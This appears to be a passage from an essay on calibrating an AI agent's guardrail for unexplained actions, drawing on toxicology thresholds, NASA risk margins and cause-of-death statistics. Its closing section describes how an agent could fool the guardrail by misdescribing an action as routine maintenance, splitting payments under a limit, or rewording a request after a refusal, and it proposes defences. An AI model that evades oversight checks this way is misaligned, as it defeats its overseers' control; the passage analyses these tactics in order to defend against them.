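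They also don't settle whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards, which is the main question for the agent's first payments. Nor do they cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. A predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still put the risk at 0.3%, because its data contain no sign that criminals send invoices that look exactly like a supplier's.

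For high-stakes uses, Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. The guardrail would then hold the payment for a person to check. This works as long as waiting is the safe option, which they assume. If the payment is for a hospital's emergency oxygen supply, blocking it may be more dangerous, so the company also needs to estimate the risk of blocking.

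## How toxicology, spaceflight and mortality statistics handle unidentified causes

Some fields already have to estimate the size of dangers they can't explain. Food regulators find traces of untested chemicals. NASA launches rockets that may fail in ways its engineers haven't listed. Health ministries publish national statistics on causes of death, although many death certificates don't give a usable cause. Each field has a rule for choosing past cases and calculating an estimate from them.

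| What is unidentified | Reference class | Number taken from it | Cases left out | Check against later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toxicity of an untested chemical | Tested chemicals of similar structure | A dose that 95% of them could reach without observed harm, divided by 100 | Very potent groups, and substances unlike the tested ones | Later collections of toxicity data gave similar values |
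| Accidents missing from a risk analysis | Earlier launch systems and reactors | The ratio of total early risk to calculated risk | Systems with only a partial risk analysis | Reconstructions of Space Shuttle risk, which also helped to set the rule |
| The cause of an ill-defined death | Deaths with a known cause | The share of each cause | Injuries, in some versions | Investigations of individual deaths |

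### A safe dose for an untested chemical

The threshold of toxicological concern is a daily dose so low that even an untested chemical is unlikely to harm people. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out how the European Food Safety Authority uses it. Assessors must know the chemical's structure and estimate how much of it people eat.

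The reference class comes from a scheme that Cramer, Ford and Hall published in 1978, which sorts chemicals using 33 questions, mostly about structure. Class I contains simple structures that the body breaks down efficiently, such as common carbohydrates. Class III contains structures that give no strong reason to presume safety or even suggest toxicity. Class II contains structures that seem less harmless than those in Class I but lack the warning signs of Class III.

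Munro and colleagues then assembled animal studies of 613 chemicals. For each chemical, they took the highest dose with no observed harm, using the most sensitive species, sex and type of effect. They set each class's threshold by dividing the 5th percentile of these doses by 100, the usual safety factor for applying animal results to people. For Class III, the 5th percentile is 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, so the threshold is 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per day.

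| Group | Threshold (micrograms per kg of body weight per day) | For a person of 60 kg (micrograms per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Cramer Class I | 30 | 1,800 |
| Cramer Class II | 9 | 540 |
| Cramer Class III | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 0.3 | 18 |
| Possible DNA-reactive mutagens or carcinogens | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

A low percentile is much safer here than an average, because a few very mild chemicals can dominate the average. Suppose the highest harmless doses of five chemicals are 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 milligrams. The average is about 222 milligrams, which is more than the harmless dose for four of the five.

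A company couldn't get the same protection just by replacing its average harm rate with a high percentile of the rates for different kinds of action. Suppose its log contains 100 equally common kinds of action, of which 97 never do harm and three do harm 10% of the time. The average harm rate is 0.3%, but the 95th percentile is zero, because a percentile doesn't reflect harm confined to the few kinds above it.

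Toxicologists deal with this problem partly by excluding the worst groups beforehand. EFSA doesn't apply the thresholds to steroids, substances that may build up in the body, or some highly potent carcinogens, such as substances resembling aflatoxin (a mould poison). It also excludes proteins, nanomaterials, metals, radioactive and other inorganic substances, and organosilicon compounds, because the database doesn't represent them. Toxicologists don't use the base rate for any of these substances, and a guardrail could treat the most novel requests the same way.

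The list of exclusions can change with new data. EFSA used to exclude hydrazines, a family of nitrogen compounds. Only two of 57 known hydrazines turned out to carry a cancer risk above one in a million at the strictest threshold, so More and colleagues removed the family from the list.

The choice of class still causes problems. Class II contains only 28 of the 613 chemicals, so its 5th percentile depends on the one or two most toxic. In 2012 EFSA's scientists recommended treating Class II substances as Class III, which lowers their threshold to a sixth of the Class II value, but a later expert workshop restored the separate class. Different programs can also put the same chemical in different classes, because programmers had to interpret the original questions.

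Several teams have since recalculated the thresholds from other data and got values broadly similar to Munro's. This is good evidence that the thresholds don't depend on one collection of chemicals, but it doesn't directly test whether people exposed below them stay healthy. Such a test would be very hard to run for thousands of trace substances.

A company could borrow the idea of limiting the dose. EFSA doesn't need to know how toxic a chemical is if people eat so little of it that even a fairly toxic one would be harmless. A guardrail could likewise allow an unexplained payment of $5 without a good estimate of h, because the worst possible loss is small. Payments above a set limit would go to a person for review, much as a chemical above its threshold needs its own safety assessment. This works for payments and for deletions of a few recoverable files, but not for the data transfer, since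 a few kilobytes can hold a password.

### NASA's allowance for risks outside the calculation

NASA can't limit a crew's exposure to a small dose, as toxicologists can with a chemical, so it has to estimate the probability of disaster. Its engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which lists accident scenarios and adds up their probabilities. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose adding an allowance to that sum for scenarios missing from the list (unknown risks) and for known scenarios that engineers rate too low (underappreciated risks). Engineers routinely keep reserves for a spacecraft's cost and mass, but safety policies had not required a reserve for the probability of losing the crew.

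The allowance is a multiple of the calculated risk:

total risk = calculated risk × (1 + margin ratio)

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a margin ratio of about 1 for a new system with familiar technology, little time pressure and managers who put safety first. The ratio rises to about 4 for a system with new technology, significant time pressure and hierarchical management that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety. Under extreme pressure it can reach 9. It falls to zero after at least 125 flights if the risk has clearly levelled off.

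They drew these ratios from the history of earlier systems. Across 19 families of launch vehicles, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, built in a hurry early in the Cold War, they estimate total initial risk was about 10 times the known risk. They estimate a ratio of about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta, which reused technology from the earlier Thor rocket.

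The figure for nuclear power is similar. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk assessment of a reactor, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. By the end of 2012, three such accidents had occurred worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000, which is four times the prediction. With only three accidents, though, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 0.8 to 12.

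### What the Shuttle's early estimates missed

The Space Shuttle provides the most detailed comparison between a calculated risk and a later reconstruction. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's final risk model, which included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues compared the results with the estimates analysts had made over the years.

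| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995, first in-house assessment, limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, unpublished assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, full assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Reconstruction for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

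The Shuttle changed over these years, so the reconstruction for the first flight can fairly be compared only with the estimates from 1982 and 1983. The estimate from engineering judgement was too low by a factor of at least 80, and the one that relied more on past failures was too low by a factor of about three. This is only one comparison, but it favours past frequencies over unaided judgement.

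No margin in NASA's guidelines would have been large enough to correct the 1982 estimate. The largest, a ratio of 9, raises 1 in 1,000 only to 1 in 100. Benjamin and colleagues say that their ratios apply only when the known risk comes from a full assessment consistent with experience of similar systems. When they removed the lessons of the two fatal accidents from the modern model, it gave a risk of about 1 in 42 for the first flight, so a ratio between 2 and 3 would have been enough. A guardrail with three hastily sampled explanations is closer to the 1982 analysis than to the modern one.

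The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up on the 25th flight. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a risk as high as 3/24, or 12.5%, so they didn't rule out the reconstructed risk of 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the earlier successes had made NASA overconfident.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank to avoid using Freon. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. It fell by about 35% after the loss of Columbia. A company shouldn't lower h just because its agent has completed another 10,000 actions, unless somebody has been finding and fixing the causes of harm.

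The reconstruction comes from a model, and it does not independently test the suggested margins because those margins are partly based on the Shuttle's history. The older rockets had no risk assessments for comparison, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the pattern of failures.

### A multiplier is the wrong shape for a single action

NASA's formula treats the unknown risk as proportional to the known one. Benjamin and colleagues defend this on the grounds that fixes prompted by one accident often help with other hazards. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the orbiter in space to look for foam damage, which also reveals damage from meteoroids. A programme that has worked hard to reduce its known risks has therefore probably reduced some unknown ones too.

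That argument is reasonable for a whole spacecraft but fails for individual actions. The represented hypotheses give an average harm probability of 0.2% for both the backup deletion and the data transfer, so any multiplier gives both the same total. The table shows the value of h that each total implies.

| Margin ratio | Total for either action | Implied h for the deletion (r = 4%) | Implied h for the transfer (r = 60%) |
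|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 10.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 45.2% | 3.2% |

The implied h is more than ten times as high for the deletion, even though the guardrail models the deletion much better, and nothing in the example supports that difference.

The comparison behind NASA's margin is more useful than the multiplier. Suppose a guardrail allowed 10,000 actions last quarter. The average residual weight was 5%, and the represented hypotheses gave an average harm probability of 0.2%, so they account for about 0.95 × 20 = 19 harms. If the company later traces 60 harms to those actions, 41 are left over. The catch-all hypothesis had 5% of the weight on 10,000 actions, equivalent to 500 whole actions, so

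h = 41 / 500 = 8.2%

The total is then 0.52% for the deletion and 5.0% for the transfer, so only the deletion goes ahead. For this estimate, the company needs the residual weights it recorded at the time and a reliable count of harms, but not a list of past unexplained cases.

But the method attributes every error to the catch-all, including those caused by setting the harm probability of a stated explanation too low. Engineers made this kind of error before both Shuttle disasters. They knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated the danger. A guardrail could make the same error even with a residual weight of zero.

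### Sharing out the unexplained deaths

Mortality statistics contain far more unexplained cases than spaceflight does, and investigators can re-examine them. A death certificate should name the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. Many instead list old age, heart failure or sepsis, which don't identify what started the chain. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Global Burden of Disease study handles these entries, known as "garbage codes". In 2015 the least specific codes accounted for 3.7% to 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on the country.

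The simplest remedy is proportional redistribution, which applies the resemblance premise to causes of death. Suppose a region records 900 deaths with a known cause, 153 of them (17%) from cancer, and 100 deaths without one. The statistician assigns 17 of the 100 unexplained deaths to cancer and divides the rest among the other causes in the same way. Statisticians usually do this separately for each age group and sex.

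Redistributing deaths with ill-defined causes can change the results substantially. In Germany, where 26% of deaths in 2017 had ill-defined causes, Wengler, Gruhl and colleagues (2021) found in *Redistributing ill-defined causes of death* that proportional redistribution more than doubled the number of deaths attributed to stroke, diabetes and lower respiratory infections. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* does not redistribute such deaths, partly because doing so might suggest more precision than the data have.

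Brazil has carried out the largest direct test. Of the 1.14 million deaths registered there in 2010, 97,314 had an ill-defined cause. Health workers investigated 30% of these, using hospital files, autopsy reports and interviews with relatives, and found a defined cause for 19,303, about two-thirds of those investigated. *Ill-defined causes of death in Brazil* (França, Teixeira and colleagues, 2014) compared these 19,303 deaths with the deaths that had a defined cause from the start.

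| Cause | Share of deaths defined from the start | Share of ill-defined deaths resolved by investigation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 |
| Endocrine diseases, such as diabetes | 6.5% | 10.2% | 1.6 |
| Circulatory diseases | 30.6% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| External causes, such as accidents and violence | 13.6% | 9.3% | 0.7 |
| Cancers | 17.0% | 9.3% | 0.5 |
| Conditions around birth | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.2 |

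If the proportional assumption were right, every ratio would be about 1. The assumption was roughly right for the common circulatory diseases but wrong by a factor of almost six for mental disorders. If a guardrail's base rate of 0.3% were off by factors in this range, h would lie between about 0.06% and 1.7%. That range doesn't affect the decision about the backup deletion, but at its upper end the guardrail would block the data transfer.

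Doctors usually diagnose a cancer before it kills, so few cancer deaths are left without an identified cause. They seem to miss mental disorders, which include alcohol dependence, as a cause of death much more often. By analogy, a guardrail's unexplained cases should include few of the harms it already detects well and many of those it has no good test for.

Some earlier methods assumed that officials record injuries properly, so they redistributed ill-defined deaths only among diseases. This implied that none of the unexplained deaths were due to injury. Injuries actually accounted for 9.3% of the resolved deaths, so the proportional estimate of 13.6% was too high but much closer than zero.

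### How far the error depends on where people look

The ratio for injuries differs from place to place. *Reliable mortality statistics for Turkey* reports that in the city of Izmir, 15.9% of deaths from external causes had an ill-defined cause on the first certificate, compared with 25.8% of natural deaths. These two rates determine how far the resemblance premise is wrong. Their ratio is about 0.6, so injuries were under-represented among the unexplained deaths, as they were across Brazil.

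The premise was more accurate in small towns in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. *Use of verbal autopsy in a national health information system* found that injuries had caused 12.6% of the ill-defined deaths investigated there. For the wider region, the published counts imply that injuries caused about 12.4% of deaths with a known cause, so proportional redistribution would have been almost exactly right. The regional register's lower figure of 9.2% is a share of all deaths, including the ill-defined ones.

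Age makes a larger difference. França, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the usefulness of mortality data*, studied 257,367 ill-defined deaths that Brazilian investigators reclassified between 2006 and 2017. In the last three years of that period, injuries accounted for 38% of these deaths among people aged 10 to 29 (homicide alone accounted for 19%), but only 3% among people aged 70 and over. The share for all ages was about 7%, which describes neither group. A company that pools unexplained file deletions with unexplained payments may get an equally uninformative average.

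A better-documented reference class can be less similar to the unexplained cases. *Influenza-associated mortality in Thailand* redistributed ill-defined deaths according to the causes of deaths in hospital, because hospital records were more accurate. But among people aged 65 and over, 87% of the ill-defined deaths had happened outside hospital, where people may well die of different causes. A company would face the same problem if its best records came from supervised tests of its agent but most of the agent's unexplained actions came from ordinary use.

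Unless an investigation reaches nearly every case, researchers still have to assume something about the rest. The Brazilian researchers applied their new proportions to the roughly 78,000 unresolved ill-defined deaths of 2010, which assumes that these resembled the 19,303 resolved ones. But officials hadn't chosen cases at random. They investigated 43% of the ill-defined deaths in the Midwest but only 22% in the North, and special committees searched for deaths linked to pregnancy, which probably raised that category's share. If we assume nothing about the unresolved deaths, injuries could have caused anywhere from 2% to 82% of all ill-defined deaths.

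More thorough investigation can narrow that range. According to *Mortality, morbidity and health in developed societies*, Finland carried out a forensic autopsy in 88.3% of its ill-defined deaths, while Denmark performed an autopsy of any kind in 3.5%. If every unclear death received a forensic autopsy, only two or three deaths in 1,000 would remain unexplained, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. *Socioeconomic differences in the use of ill-defined causes of death* found that redistribution has a negligible effect on the inequalities it measured when the ill-defined share is small. Redistribution likewise has little effect on h when the residual weight is low.

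Recorded explanations can also be wrong. *Accidents and undetermined deaths* cites a Norwegian study in which autopsy moved the underlying cause of death to a different chapter of the international classification in 32% of cases. The error rate among all deaths is probably lower, because doctors may request autopsies mainly when they have doubts. Still, the finding is another reason for a company to check a sample of its explained actions too.

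### Estimating the hidden part from regional differences

Demographers can use differences between regions to estimate the causes of ill-defined deaths, without investigating each death or assuming that these deaths resemble the rest. If regions with more ill-defined deaths consistently record fewer strokes, and nothing else accounts for the difference, many of the ill-defined deaths were probably strokes. The French demographer Sully Ledermann proposed this method in the 1950s, and Grigoriev, Bonnet and Perdrix (2024) refined it in *Method for redistributing ill-defined causes of death*.

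A company could adapt this if it knows how much harm each department suffered but can't trace the harm to particular actions. Suppose 2% of actions are unexplained in one department and 10% in another, and their harm rates are 0.26% and 0.50%. The second department's share of unexplained actions is 8 percentage points higher and its harm rate is 0.24 points higher, so the harm rate for unexplained actions is about 3 percentage points above the rate for explained ones (0.24 ÷ 8 = 3%). That puts the harm rate at 0.2% for explained actions and 3.2% for unexplained ones.

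The calculation is valid only if the departments would otherwise be equally safe. If the second handles payments and the first only schedules meetings, the extra harm may be unrelated to missing explanations. With 20 departments, the company could at least check whether the pattern holds among those doing similar work.

### Chemicals don't try to pass

An AI agent's behaviour can depend on the rule that judges it, either because the agent reasons about the rule or because training rewards actions that the rule allows. Aflatoxin, by contrast, doesn't become harder to recognise when EFSA publishes its exclusions, and patients who die don't choose which diagnoses their doctors miss. None of the evidence from these fields shows how reliable a base rate remains when behaviour depends on the rule.

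Classification is the step most open to manipulation. A chemist can measure a molecule's structure, but a guardrail may rely partly on the agent's own account of what an action is for. If the guardrail puts "routine maintenance" in a low-risk class, an agent can get a lower h by describing its action that way. The company would do better to define its classes by things the agent can't easily misdescribe, such as which files an action changes, which machines it contacts and how much money it moves.

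An agent can also easily get around a limit on size by splitting a payment. If the limit is $5 per unexplained payment, it could make 1,000 payments of $4.99. EFSA's treatment of mixtures suggests a defence. When chemists have identified only part of a mixture, but have shown that it contains nothing from the excluded groups, More and colleagues allow a single threshold for the unknown components combined. A guardrail could likewise set one daily limit for the total of an agent's unexplained payments.

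The risks also differ in how stable they are. A chemical's toxicity to people stays much the same from one decade to the next, which is partly why later checks supported Munro's thresholds. The Shuttle's risk changed by 80% after a change in how foam was applied, and an AI agent may run on a different model within months. An allowance for AI actions would therefore need an expiry date, or at least a new count of harms after every upgrade.

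EFSA's rules also prevent manufacturers from relying on the threshold where European food law requires toxicity data, as it does for the active ingredients of pesticides. EFSA often uses the threshold for impurities and breakdown products, which nobody adds to food on purpose, though it also uses it for flavourings, which are added deliberately. A company could similarly accept a base rate for an unexplained action during ordinary work, but require specific evidence of safety when the agent has reworded a request after a refusal.
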